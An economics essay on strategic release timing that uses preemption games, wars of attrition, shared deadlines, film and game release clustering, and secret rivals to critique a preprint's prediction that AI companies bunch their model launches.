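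Park and Smith use the rank factor v(x) = 4/3 − θ + 2θx − x², which is highest for a firm when a fraction θ of its rivals have released before it. We can model the value of a release with the curve g(t) from Qi's example, which peaks at 0.715 at date 2.40. If θ is 0.2, the rank factor is 1.13 for the first firm to release and 0.53 for the last, so firms are fearful.

Firms in the rush get the average rank factor of the places they fill, and this must equal the rank factor of the next firm to release. That makes the rush a fraction 3θ/2 of all firms, or 30 per cent, with a rank factor of 1.163. These firms must also earn the same as the last firm, which releases at 2.40:

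1.163g(t) = 0.533 × 0.715, and so g(t) = 0.328.

The rush therefore happens at about date 0.42. If θ is 0.8, firms are greedy and the pattern reverses. The first 70 per cent release one by one from date 2.40, and the other 30 per cent release together just after date 11.

In both cases each firm earns 0.381. If they all released at 2.40, they would earn 0.715 on average, but a fearful firm would release just before the others and a greedy one just after them. When θ is between ⅓ and ⅔, firms are neither fearful nor greedy, and releasing together at the best date is an equilibrium. Milder fear also produces a rush that is larger and closer to the peak. With θ at 0.3, for example, 45 per cent of firms release together at about 0.57.

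These results fit a market with hundreds of app developers better than one with four or five large firms, where each launch visibly changes which ranks remain. They also hold only if a middle position is the best one. In Qi's example, the first firm gets the largest share, so firms don't have this reason to rush.

### Qi's prediction about AI launches

In Qi's preprint, the model's payoffs rule out both firms releasing at the preemption date, which is 0.38 in the example. Qi nevertheless presents this joint release as the main result, predicts that AI companies will bunch their releases, and cites launches that fell close together as confirmation.

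At the preemption date, a follower earns as much as the leader, αg(t), while a firm that ties earns half of g(t). Following is therefore better than tying for any α above ½, and a firm that knew its rival would release at 0.38 would wait until 2.40.

Firms would not release together at any other date either. Before 0.38, a firm would gain even more by letting its rival release alone. After 0.38, each firm would rather release before its rival, since a late joint release is worth at most 0.358 to each firm and leading at the same date is worth 0.501.

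Parts of the preprint are consistent with this. It proves that two firms cannot both plan to release at the same date before 2.40, and it calculates the preemption date by assuming that the follower waits until 2.40. An appendix adds that the firms randomise to deal with ties. However, randomising at the preemption date does not produce a tie in Fudenberg and Tirole's method or in a related model in *Quick or Persistent?* (2015).

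The launches themselves are weak evidence. Qi's first examples, GPT-4 in March 2023, Gemini in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, are spread over a year. The stronger case is November 2025, when Qi counts four launches within six days. By the preprint's dates, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Those three alone span seven days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came out between the 12th and the 24th. Four launches in less than two weeks are still a noticeable cluster, but something other than this model has to explain them.

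Qi suggests that rivals release at almost the same time once one launch looks imminent. Firms may well react to signs of a rival's launch, but in this model, a firm whose rival launches at 0.38 spends another two units of time improving its own product.

The preprint's extension to more firms produces a bunch of releases, but not the one Qi describes. The first firm to release still gets a share α, and the others split the rest equally, whatever order they release in. With four firms and α at 0.7, one releases at about 0.11, when its product has reached only a tenth of full quality. The other three gain nothing by releasing before each other, so they all release at 2.40. They bunch because they started on the same day and their products improve at the same rate.

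### Bunching without strategy

Real firms can share a schedule like this. Phone makers that wait for the same new processor cannot ship before the supplier delivers it. AI companies that train on the same generation of chips, or build on the same published method, may finish within weeks of each other. Their launches would fall close together even if they sold to separate customers.

Common causes can also make firms appear to react to one another. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite studies of computer-controlled machine tools, cash machines and supermarket scanners that all found firms became more likely to adopt after a rival had. The original studies attributed this to the spread of information or other spillovers, and Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler offer preemption as an alternative. But a sudden improvement in the machines could produce the same pattern, because it would give all the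 firms a reason to adopt at around the same time.

Even precise release dates cannot show on their own whether rivals launched together by chance. Yearly figures are less useful still, since two firms that adopted eleven months apart can appear to have adopted together. Singling out a fortnight with many launches does not settle the question either. A fair test would include every comparable launch over several years and estimate how often launches would fall that close together if their schedules were unrelated.

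The most useful additional record would be the date each product was ready to ship. If a common cause explains the close launches, the products should become ready at about the same time, and each firm should then test for as long as it would without a rival. If firms are choosing their dates strategically, launches may be close together even though the products became ready months apart. Firms holding back together would leave finished products unreleased for a long time, while firms in a race would cut their testing short.

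Comparing groups of firms would also help identify the cause. Companies that share a supplier but do not compete should still release products at about the same time if the supplier is the cause. Rivals with different suppliers should do so only if they are responding to each other or have something else in common, such as a scientific advance.

Setbacks that hit only one firm could provide the clearest evidence of whether rivals release together because they respond to each other's dates or because of a common cause. Suppose a fire at one phone maker's factory delays its handset by three months. The fire does not affect the rival's suppliers or engineers, so if the rival moves its launch, it was probably taking the first firm's date into account. If the rival launches on schedule, a common cause becomes more likely, although the rival may have learned of the delay too late to change its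 plans.

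## What a shared deadline changes

A shared deadline can bring rivals' releases together, or it can make them all earlier but still leave them apart. The result depends on what happens at the deadline and on whether the firms would rather lead or follow. Qi's example allows an easy comparison of deadlines because the firms and products can stay the same. With no deadline, one firm releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, and each earns 0.215.

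### A latest date

Suppose that a product released after date D earns nothing, perhaps because buyers will have spent their budgets by then. A deadline later than 2.40 makes no difference, since both firms have released before it arrives. If D is earlier than 2.40, the follower can no longer wait for its best date. The value of its product is still rising at D, so it releases at the last moment and earns (1 − α)g(D). The leader goes at the date when leading pays the same as following:

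αg(t) = (1 − α)g(D), and so g(t) = ((1 − α)/α) g(D).

If D is 1, g(D) is 0.572, so g(t) has to be 0.245. The leader therefore releases at about 0.29.

| Latest date | Leader's date | Follower's date | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.212 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.112 |

A deadline of 1 makes the leader release earlier, even though it would have met that deadline with plenty of time to spare. The deadline forces the follower to sell a less finished product, which makes following less attractive, so both firms try harder to release first. The first product reaches the market at 25 per cent of full quality instead of 32 per cent.

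The gap between the releases also shrinks, from about 2.0 to 0.7, which an outsider might take as a sign that the firms had started to coordinate. The two dates never meet, however tight the deadline is. With α at 0.7, the leader always releases before the halfway point of the time available.

Many deadlines are less strict than this, and a late product loses only part of its value. Waiting from date 1 to 2.40 raises the value of the follower's product from 0.572 to 0.715, so the follower will miss a deadline of 1 unless being late loses it more than about 20 per cent of that value. For a deadline of 2, a loss of just over 1 per cent is enough to make it release on time.

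Even a deadline that the follower misses can affect the leader. If lateness costs 10 per cent and the deadline is 1, the follower still releases at 2.40 but earns only 0.193. The leader moves its release from 0.38 to about 0.34, so the deadline's effect on timing appears only in the leader's release date.

A shared deadline can lead firms to release together if they would otherwise both hold back. In the earlier example of two firms with older products to protect, both could wait until year 40 to adopt a new technology. Suppose the supplier will stop selling it after year 30. Adopting together in year 30 is worth 0.060 to each firm, while adopting early is still worth at most 0.050. Both can therefore wait until year 30, provided each trusts the other to wait.

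### An end nobody can foresee

The market may also close without warning. Let this happen at a rate of 0.1, which means a chance of roughly 10 per cent in each unit of time, and suppose that a firm that has not released by then earns nothing. The chance that the market is still open at date t is e^(−0.1t). Multiplying g(t) by this chance gives

e^(−0.2t)(1 − e^(−t)),

which is what g(t) would be if the discount rate were 0.2 instead of 0.1. The risk of closure works exactly like extra impatience. The stand-alone date becomes ln(6), or 1.79, and the same steps as before put the leader's date at about 0.31.

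A closure could also end sales of products already on the market. If profits arrive at a steady rate after release, that risk reduces the expected value of every release by the same proportion. The firms earn less, but their release dates stay at 0.31 and 1.79.

The market in this example closes at date 10 on average. A known deadline at date 10 would have no effect, because both firms would have released long before then. The random deadline brings the follower's release forward by 0.6 because it might come early. Vague warnings that a market could close at any time may therefore hurry firms more than a definite date several years away.

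The leader hurries because the risk of closure makes following worth 19 per cent less, since the follower has to survive until 1.79 and even then its product is less finished than it would have been at 2.40. The leader is not hurrying out of fear of the closure itself, which has less than a 4 per cent chance of arriving before 0.38.

### An earliest date

Suppose neither firm may release before date E. If E is earlier than 0.38, the race goes on as before. If it is later, both firms are waiting when the date arrives, and each would like to be the only one to release.

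A firm that expects its rival to release at E can release too and earn M(E), or it can wait until 2.40 and earn 0.215. It prefers to release too if

½g(E) ≥ 0.215, or g(E) ≥ 0.429,

which is true from about E = 0.61. From then on, both release as soon as they can. Holding back no longer makes sense for either, because sharing the market today is better than taking 30 per cent of it later.

When the earliest release date, E, is between 0.38 and 0.61, a joint release is still worse for a firm than following. One firm may release at E while the other waits, or both may choose at random whether to release. In Fudenberg and Tirole's equilibrium with endless rounds, the chance of a joint release is 46 per cent when E is 0.5 and approaches 100 per cent as E approaches 0.61.

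| Earliest date | First release | Second release | Quality of first and second product | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | 32% and 91% | 0.215 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% and 50% | 0.235 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 63% and 63% | 0.286 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 86% and 86% | 0.354 |
| 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 91% and 91% | 0.358 |

An earliest date can therefore bunch rivals in a race where a latest date cannot. But it also makes the second product worse for any E between 0.61 and 2.40. With E at 1, the first product is twice as good as it would have been without the rule, but the second is much worse. Without the rule, the second firm would have lost the race and used the extra time to improve its product. Under the rule it still has a chance of half the market, so it releases at 1 as well.

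This matters for safety standards. Qi treats them as earliest release dates because quality in the model depends only on development time. A standard that a product can meet early in development would improve the first release but could still leave the market with two half-finished products.

Any earliest release date between 0.61 and about 8.5 leaves both firms better off than racing, even though a product held back until 8.5 loses more than half its value to delay. The firms gain because neither can use the waiting time to get ahead.

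Earliest and latest dates can apply together, as when a trade fair accepts new products only during a set period. If the latest date is 1, a firm that follows earns only 0.172, so it is more willing to accept a tie. Both firms then release at the earliest date, E, if E is at least about 0.44, rather than 0.61. A short release window therefore makes firms more likely to release together at its start.

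These results depend heavily on Qi's assumption that a lead of any length is worth 40 per cent of the market. If a short lead were worth little, a firm could let its rival go first at E and release a better product a few weeks later. The two firms would then release close together instead of at the same time.

### Deadlines when firms prefer to go second

A deadline has a different effect in a waiting game. Suppose two firms each have a new kind of product. The first to release has to explain it to buyers, and the second earns a prize of 1. Waiting costs each firm 0.5 per unit of time. A firm that has not released by date 3 will release at a trade fair on that date. If both release there, each gets half the prize.

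*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* shows how to solve games like this one by working back from the deadline. A firm that gives way at date t has paid 0.5t and wins nothing, so its payoff is −0.5t. If both firms hold out until the fair, each gets half the prize but has paid 1.5, for a payoff of −1. The two payoffs are equal at date 2. After that, holding out until the fair costs a firm less than the half prize it is sure to get there, so neither gives way.

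Before date 2, each firm gives way at a random time. A firm will wait a moment longer only if the chance of winning the prize in that moment covers the cost of waiting. Since the prize is 1 and the cost is 0.5 per unit of time, its rival must give way at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. The chance that a given firm holds out until date 2 is e^(−1), or 37 per cent, and the chance that both do is e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent.

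The first release therefore has a 63 per cent chance of coming before date 1 and an 86 per cent chance of coming before date 2. If both firms are still waiting at date 2, neither releases its product for one unit of time, and then both release at the fair. An outsider might take the quiet period as a sign that neither product is ready.

The quiet period has the same length for any deadline later than date 1, because the half prize always covers exactly one unit of waiting. Bringing the fair forward leaves less time for a firm to give way beforehand, so the chance that both release at the fair rises from 37 per cent at date 2 to 61 per cent at date 1.5. If the fair is at date 1 or earlier, neither firm gives way, and both are certain to release there.

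When the fair is at date 3, each firm's expected payoff is zero because waiting costs the firms as much as they expect to win. When the fair is at date 0.5, each earns 0.25. An early deadline helps these firms because it ends a costly standoff, whereas the firms in Qi's race earn less when the deadline is early.

The game with the fair at date 3 has other equilibria too. In some, one firm releases at the start because it expects the other to hold out. In others, one firm releases at the start with some probability, after which both give way at random as before.

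#### Unequal costs

The pattern of random release followed by a quiet period is also fragile. As *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* points out, the pattern requires both firms to stop giving way on exactly the same date, which is unlikely unless the firms are identical.

Suppose waiting costs one firm 0.6 per unit of time and the other still pays 0.5. Until about date 2.17, the first firm would rather give way than hold out, but the second will hold out from date 2 onwards. Between these dates, the first firm knows that its rival will not move, so it gives way immediately. The second firm foresees this and has no reason to give way shortly before date 2, so the first firm should give way even sooner. The argument repeats back to the start, where the firm with the higher cost releases at once.

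So a small difference in costs leads to an immediate release instead of a long and uncertain wait. But the argument requires each firm to know the other's cost precisely. Firms that only suspect they have the lower cost might both wait.

#### What happens to the prize at the deadline

The half prize makes it worthwhile to hold out for the fair. In other cases, the advantage of going second may shrink as the deadline approaches. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* cites a model by David Kreps and Robert Wilson in which two firms fight over a market that lasts for a fixed time. The firm that stays longer has the market to itself, but only for the time left.

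The same thing can happen in the release example if the prize falls steadily from 1 at the start to nothing at date 3. The cost of waiting stays the same while the prize shrinks, so each firm must give way at an increasing rate to keep the other willing to wait. The rate is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 at date 1 and 1.5 at date 2. The chance that one of them has released by date 2 is 96 per cent, and the two never reach the deadline together.

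A deadline may also impose a loss on any firm that misses it, as with oil companies that hold neighbouring leases. Each would like the other to drill first, because a neighbour's well shows whether the area has oil, but a company that has not drilled by the deadline loses its lease. Just before the deadline, drilling is clearly better than losing the lease, so neither company would let the date pass. In a continuous-time model, this leaves no equilibrium in which both companies drill at random dates, and one drills at the start instead.

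That result depends partly on treating time as continuous. If time is divided into days, companies have a last day on which to drill, and a random equilibrium exists again. Real leases expire on a particular day, so the version with separate days is probably the better guide.

#### An old product that still sells

A firm with an older product that still sells may lose nothing by waiting. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) studies two players that earn income while they wait and must act by a fixed deadline. When one moves, the other may earn more for a while, but it incurs a penalty for being last. For example, a shop that keeps its low price after its rival has raised prices may attract more customers and then run out of stock.

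Each player chooses its date in advance and cannot change it. No pair of definite dates is an equilibrium. A player that plans to move first can gain by moving slightly later, as long as it stays ahead of the other. If both plan to move on the same date, each would rather move slightly earlier to avoid being last.

The players therefore choose their dates at random. In the equilibrium that Stańczak and Struski construct, each individual date, including the deadline itself, has zero probability of being chosen. Players could still move close together by chance, but they don't cluster at the deadline as they do at the trade fair, because a player who waited until then would move last.

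Stańczak and Struski also distinguish a calendar deadline from a limit that a player reaches through its own activity. The shop's stock runs down as customers buy, and faster once its rival has raised prices. A phone maker with a warehouse of old handsets can similarly wait until they are gone, but a rival with a smaller stock will reach its limit sooner. A seemingly shared seasonal deadline may therefore be several private ones that fall close together.

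### Busy dates and quiet dates

Film studios are the standard example of firms competing for a demand peak. A holiday weekend draws a large audience but also other studios' releases. *Movie release strategy* describes the choice of release date as a trade-off between demand and competition.

Suppose two equally popular films can open either on a holiday weekend or a week later. The holiday audience is 3 million and the later audience is 1 million. If both open on the holiday, each sells 1.5 million tickets. A studio that moved its film would sell only 1 million, so both stay. A studio accepts the crowded date whenever half the holiday audience is larger than the entire later audience.

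If one studio moved its film to a different week, the two studios together would sell 4 million tickets instead of the 3 million they sell when both films open on the holiday. But the studio that moved would lose half a million sales, while its rival would gain 1.5 million. Unless the rival can pay it to move, both films open on the holiday.

If the holiday audience is only 1.5 million, each studio would rather have a quiet week to itself than share the holiday, but each would prefer that the other move. If neither can see the other's plan and they cannot settle who moves, in the symmetric equilibrium each chooses the holiday with probability 0.8. Both then open on the holiday 64 per cent of the time and in the quiet week 4 per cent of the time. Each sells 0.9 million tickets on average, whereas they would average 1.25 million if they opened in separate weeks.

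Clustering can therefore have two explanations. The date may be so good that each studio's best choice is to release then despite the crowding. Or the studios may have failed to coordinate, and at least one would have gained by moving had it known the other's plan.

A studio can win the holiday weekend by spending more on its film. Suppose the holiday audience is 2.5 million, large enough that two studios with equally appealing films both keep the date and sell 1.25 million tickets each. If one studio spends enough to attract 65 per cent of a shared audience, the other would sell only 0.875 million tickets and does better by moving. The first studio then sells 2.5 million tickets instead of 1.25 million, and part of that gain comes from having the weekend to itself rather than from having a better film.

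Belleflamme and Paolini (2015) study this strategy in a model where two studios choose their budgets and then set their release dates at the same time. Either both films open at the peak, or one studio secures the peak by spending more and the other delays. They test the model on more than 1,500 American films released in ten countries over 13 years and find that films with higher budgets open closer to peaks in demand.

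This fits the model, but it would also happen if studios gave their most promising films both the most money and the best dates. Testing the more specific claim that a large budget deters rivals would require comparing weekends when rivals knew an expensive film was coming with similar weekends when they did not.

### Evidence from films and video games

Films are good for studying release dates because studios have few other ways to compete once a film is finished. Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, points out that films do not compete on price and that their sales fade quickly. A studio that picks a bad opening weekend cannot make up for it with cheaper tickets or wait for the audience to come later.

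The value of a release date is hard to measure. Ticket sales rise on holiday weekends partly because more people want to go to the cinema and partly because studios save their best films for those weekends. A researcher who treated the whole rise as extra demand would overestimate the holiday's value, making a crowded holiday look like a sensible choice. Separating the two effects requires an estimate of how many people would have seen each film on another date.

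*Not All Rivals Look Alike* (Einav, 2010) estimates a model in which film distributors choose release dates in sequence, each with some information the others lack. The results suggest that distributors schedule too many films around big holiday weekends, and that moving some of them by one or two weeks would raise box office revenue.

This is the most direct evidence that a demand peak can draw rivals too close together. But a rise in industry revenue does not mean that each studio made a mistake. In the example with a 3 million holiday audience, total sales rise if one studio moves, but the studio that moves still loses. Evidence of a mistake would have to show that the studio would have earned more on another date, given its rivals' release dates.

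The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about demand and about what distributors know. A studio may choose a date for reasons that don't show up in box office figures, such as a promise to an actor or a plan to sell the film to home viewers later in the year. If so, a date that looks too crowded may still be the right one.

Changes to announced dates show more about how studios respond to each other than final dates do. In 1992, Columbia Pictures moved *A Few Good Men* from 18 to 11 December, when Twentieth Century Fox had planned to open *Hoffa*. Jack Nicholson starred in both films, and Fox moved *Hoffa* to Christmas Day. The final dates alone would show that the films opened two weeks apart, but not that one had displaced the other.

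*Strategic Microscheduling of Movies* (Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward, 2017) looks for this behaviour across the American market. It counts two films as close competitors if they share an actor, director or genre, and compares each film's initially planned release date with its final one. Studios were more likely to reschedule a film when it faced more close competition on its planned date.

Moving a film to a date with less competition seems to raise its revenue, by an average of 7 to 8 per cent according to ZEW's *Strategic Change of a Movie’s Release Date Drives up Sales*, a press release about the study from a German economic research institute. Studios do not choose at random which films to move, so the increase may be partly due to the films themselves. For instance, a studio might put more effort into rescheduling a film that it expects to do well. But the increase is consistent with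 Einav's finding that some films would earn more on less crowded dates.

These results also suggest that announcing a date does not fully bind a studio. Studios can still change dates to avoid some collisions before opening night. Einav's result implies that they do not avoid all of them, perhaps because neither studio wants to be the one that moves, or because a holiday release is worthwhile even with a competitor.

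Video games offer a second test. Engelstätter and Ward (2013), in *Strategic timing of entry*, use one data set on industry sales and another on what consumers play. They sort games into niches by features such as genre, age rating and console, and find that in most niches, games compete more strongly with each other than with games in other niches. Sales fall quickly after the opening weekend, so a niche usually has only a few current titles at a time. Publishers tend to avoid weeks when their niche is already relatively well supplied.

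This is consistent with the evidence that films cluster. Two publishers can both aim for the weeks before Christmas but choose different weeks, or release a racing game and a puzzle game in the same week. A count of all releases would then show bunching even though releases within each niche were spread out. Any claim that firms bunch therefore has to specify which products compete and how far apart two dates must be to count as separate.

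A short delay helps more in both industries than it would in Qi's market. A film or game earns much of its money soon after it opens, so releasing a week later can avoid most of a rival's competition. In Qi's example, 70 per cent of the buyers are already committed to the rival by then, and a week's delay does not recover them. Evidence that film studios avoid each other's release dates is therefore weak support for expecting the same of firms whose customers stay with the first product they choose.

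### A cut-off date in law

The European Union's AI Act could have given companies a reason to release general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, before 2 August 2025. The Act's duties for providers of these models began to apply on that date. Under Article 111(3) of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that had already put a model on the EU market has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line, while a provider that released a model later had to comply from the start.

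The duties include preparing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Qi notes that they also include adversarial evaluations and incident reporting for models with what the Act calls systemic risk. A provider that releases a model just before the cut-off could postpone this work by two years. Companies often replace their models sooner than that, so the provider might withdraw the model before the work was due.

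However, the saving is smaller than it looks. A company that plans another model within a few months needs the staff and procedures for that one anyway, because the extra time applies only to models already on the market. The European Commission also could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, so a company that missed the cut-off faced no immediate fine.

In the terms of Qi's example, the cut-off is a soft latest date, and missing it means bearing the cost of complying early. A small cost is enough to bring a launch forward only slightly. The cut-off is therefore most likely to have brought forward launches of models that were nearly ready, while a company with a year of work left had little reason to rush.

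Launch dates alone cannot show whether any company timed a release to the cut-off. A model that came out in late July 2025 may have been due then all along, and AI companies, unlike film studios, rarely announce exact dates months ahead. An internal schedule showing that managers moved a launch from August to July after discussing the rule would be better evidence. Where a company launched could also be evidence. The extra time depends on when a model reaches the EU market, so a company aiming for the cut-off would have had a reason to launch in Europe by 1 August even if it was not ready to launch elsewhere.

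## What firms can see of each other

A firm's choice of release date can depend on what it knows about its rival, even when products, costs and buyers stay the same. The firm may see its rival's launch but not the rival's progress beforehand, or it may learn about the launch only after committing to its own date.

### Fixed dates and visible launches

In Qi's example, one firm releases at 0.38, and the other sees the launch and keeps developing until 2.40. Suppose instead that both firms must fix their dates at the start, without seeing each other's choice. No definite date is safe, because a rival that guessed it would release just before it, so each firm picks a date at random. If H(t) is the chance that the rival has released by date t, a firm that releases at t expects to earn

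(0.7 − 0.4H(t)) g(t).

A firm's expected payoff must be the same for every release date it might pick. It earns 0.215 at the earliest such date, 0.38, when it is certain to be first, and also at the latest, 2.40, when it is certain to be second.

The firms therefore earn the same as in the visible race, but they release at different times. The median time is 0.49 for the first release and 0.82 for the second. A firm that has lost the race doesn't know it, so it doesn't use the extra time to improve its product. At 0.82 a product has reached only 56 per cent of full quality, compared with 91 per cent at 2.40.

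Many firms learn of a rival's decision only after a delay, called the observation lag. A phone maker sees a rival's launch the same day, but the rival may have settled on the date months earlier, when it booked factory time and advertising. If the lag is long, both firms may have fixed their dates before either can react.

Being able to react to a rival matters less when firms would rather release second. *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games* (Sun, 2025) compares three cases in which products improve over time: both firms can precommit to a release date they cannot change, only one can, or neither can. The firms release at different dates in all three cases.

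The table below uses Sun's numerical example, with time converted to months at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Sun gives the dates for the case in which both firms precommit, and the other rows follow from the same profit formulas.

| Who precommits | First release | Second release | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 6.8 months | 25.5 months | 0.0028 | 0.0165 |
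| Neither firm | 7.1 months | 25.6 months | 0.0028 | 0.0161 |
| The second firm only | 6.4 months | 22.7 months | 0.0025 | 0.0168 |

The dates barely differ between the first two rows because neither firm is trying to get ahead of the other. In the earlier technology adoption example, where leading was the better role, letting firms react moved the first adoption from about year 15 to year 7.

If only one firm can commit to a release date in advance, it chooses to release second, and it sets an earlier date than it otherwise would. This shortens the time its rival has the market to itself, so the rival also releases earlier, with a worse product. The committed firm then faces weaker competition.

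Whether firms would choose to precommit depends on the procedure. Sun finds that both firms precommit if, before either names a date, each sees whether the other has decided to precommit. If precommitting means naming a date immediately, one firm does so and the other waits to respond.

### Rivals working in secret

A firm may not know that it has a rival. In 1856 Charles Darwin was torn between finishing a full account of natural selection and quickly publishing a sketch of it. Two years later, he learned from a parcel that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same idea. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) uses this case to illustrate a race between two researchers. Each has an idea at a random moment, keeps it secret and decides how long to develop it. The first to publish gets everything, and the other learns only then that there was a rival.

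Let L(m) be what an idea is worth if its owner develops it for a time m and publishes first. Let h be the chance per unit of time that the rival publishes next, given that it has not yet done so. The researcher should publish when

L′(m) / L(m) = h.

The left side is the rate at which waiting increases the idea's value, and the right side is the rate at which the researcher risks losing the idea. As long as the left side is larger, the researcher does better to wait.

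If ideas arrive at a constant rate λ, both researchers wait the same length of time and h equals λ. With g(m) from Qi's example as the value, the condition becomes

e^m = 1 + 1/(0.1 + λ).

The previous section gave the same stand-alone date for a market that could close without warning. An unseen rival poses the same risk to a researcher who would get nothing for coming second.

In Qi's example, though, an overtaken firm still gets 30 per cent of the market. It can go on developing until 2.40 and earn F = 0.215, so being overtaken costs it only L(m) − F, and the condition becomes

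L′(m) = h(L(m) − F).

This expression also appeared in the earlier discussion of ties, where a rival had to release at random, at the rate that kept a firm willing to wait. Here neither firm has to randomise, because neither knows when the other started.

| Rate at which a rival's product arrives | Development time if the second firm gets nothing | Development time if it gets 30 per cent | Quality if it gets 30 per cent |
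|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 43% |
| Extremely high | Close to 0 | 0.38 | 32% |

Of the assumptions in this section, the one behind the 30 per cent columns best fits firms that see a rival's launch at once but cannot see how close the rival is to being ready. Such a firm releases later than it would if both firms knew they had started together, because the rival may still be far behind. How much later depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to launch early, so a mistaken belief about the rival can move the release date as much as a real change in the rival.

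In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010) find the same two extremes in a related model. When rivals rarely appear, a firm acts much like the first adopter in Reinganum's model, and when they appear almost immediately, the race is as intense as in Fudenberg and Tirole's.

#### More rivals and faster discovery

Extra competitors raise the risk of being overtaken. If a firm faces two unseen rivals instead of one, and each gets ideas at a rate of 0.5, the total risk rises from 0.5 to 1. If the losers get nothing, development time falls from 0.98 to 0.65. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that if ideas become more frequent over time and nothing else changes, later ideas get less development than earlier ones. Better tools for discovery can therefore lower the quality of released products. Better tools for development can raise it if they make each extra month of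 work more valuable.

When researchers differ in ability, the one who has ideas faster waits longer, because a slower opponent is less of a threat. The faster researcher therefore tends to produce both more ideas and better-developed ones.

Hurrying can delay a product that has to pass a review. Suppose that an application prepared for m years takes 1/m years to get approval, and that the first firm to apply wins the market. A firm without a rival would prepare for one year and get approval a year later. Now suppose that an unseen rival's ideas arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The firm applies after only 0.41 years, but the rushed application takes another 2.45 years to pass, so the product reaches the market almost a year later than it would without a rival.

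#### Progress in steps

In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), an innovation can improve repeatedly. Each firm's progress comes in jumps of random size at random times, which only that firm can see. Each firm must pay to stay in the race and can end the race at any moment, for example by filing a patent.

In one equilibrium, a firm stops and files once its innovation meets a standard that falls over time. It knows only that its rival has not yet filed, so the rival's innovation must be below the current standard. The longer both have been working, the more likely the rival is to be just below that standard. The firm therefore worries more that the rival will file first, and settles for a smaller advance.

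Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, under some conditions on payoffs, races last longer when firms' progress is secret than when everyone can see it. Secrecy limits the usual preemption because a firm cannot tell when its rival is about to file. They suggest that research becoming harder to keep secret could be one reason why American patenting has accelerated since the mid-1980s, with firms hurrying to patent smaller advances.

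The risk of being overtaken by an unseen rival can fall over time as well as rise. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model, the value of a release depends on the calendar date, so a firm that starts late is no worse off than one that has been waiting. Early starters spread their releases over an interval. The risk is highest near the start of that interval and then tends to fall. It rises again later, once new arrivals have so little to gain from waiting that they release immediately.

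### Private evidence about the product

In the models discussed so far, a firm knows that more development would improve its product. A firm may also be unsure whether its product works at all, and have to test it to find out. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two firms that can pay to test a technology before releasing or abandoning it. A test may prove that the technology works or that it doesn't. Tests expose a bad technology faster than they confirm a good one, so a firm that has found no proof either way becomes more confident that the technology works. Neither firm can see the other's test results, or whether the other has released or quit.

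A firm on its own would test until it was confident enough to release. If there are two rival firms and initial confidence is fairly low, each tests for a while and then releases at a random time after that. Each firm waits at first because it has a lot to learn and little reason to expect its rival to launch, but as testing continues it has less to learn and more reason to fear a rival launch. If initial confidence is lower still, there is an equilibrium in which one firm gives up immediately and leaves the other to test.

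When both firms are fairly optimistic, they may not test at all. Suppose each thinks the product has a 60 per cent chance of being good. The firm that releases first gains 1 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Releasing at the same time as the rival lowers a firm's payoff by 0.4, and releasing second lowers it by 2.5, because the firm pays to launch into a market its rival has already taken.

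In one equilibrium of this example, each firm releases immediately with probability ½ and otherwise abandons the product. The expected payoff from releasing is 0.2 − ½ × 0.4 = 0, the same as from abandoning. If a firm stayed to test, a rival would already have released half the time. Even if the test showed that the product was good, the firm's expected payoff from releasing would be 1 − ½ × 2.5 = −0.25, so the test would have no value.

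That penalty for coming second is harsher than in the main version of Bai's model. A firm that could test for free and still profit from coming second would prefer to test. The result also depends on firms being unable to see each other's launches. If they could, a firm that saw no launch at the start would know that its rival had quit, and it could then take its time testing. Bai's assumption therefore fits cases with a long observation lag better than cases where everyone sees launches immediately.

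#### Sharing the results of failed tests

Hearing that a rival has found a serious fault in its product could stop a firm from releasing a similar one. There is some evidence of this from the drug industry. Joshua Krieger found in a 2021 study that companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival abandoned one based on similar technology, even though they then had less competition.

Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, ask whether firms should have to publish failed tests. Their firms consider the same risky project, and only the first to invest can earn anything. Each firm sees its own test results at no cost. Only a bad project can fail a test, and it eventually will.

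Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, investing costs 0.8, and a good product earns 1. A firm expects to break even when it is 80 per cent sure that the product is good. If the product is bad, each firm's tests reveal this at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

If failures are public, each firm can count its rivals' clean records as well as its own. Two firms become 80 per cent sure at date 0.69, and four firms at date 0.35. If failures are private, no firm invests before date 1.39, when its own clean record is enough to make it 80 per cent sure.

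After that date, firms face what economists call a winner's curse because they can't see each other's failures. A firm about to invest first can't tell whether its rival is still waiting or has found a fault and quietly given up. Being first is therefore a sign that the product may be faulty, so firms wait longer and invest at dates they pick at random.

In both cases, competition pushes the firms to invest as soon as they expect to break even. Their average profit is zero, and 20 per cent of the products that reach the market are bad. Publishing failures gives firms better information, but they respond by investing sooner, so the products they release are no more reliable.

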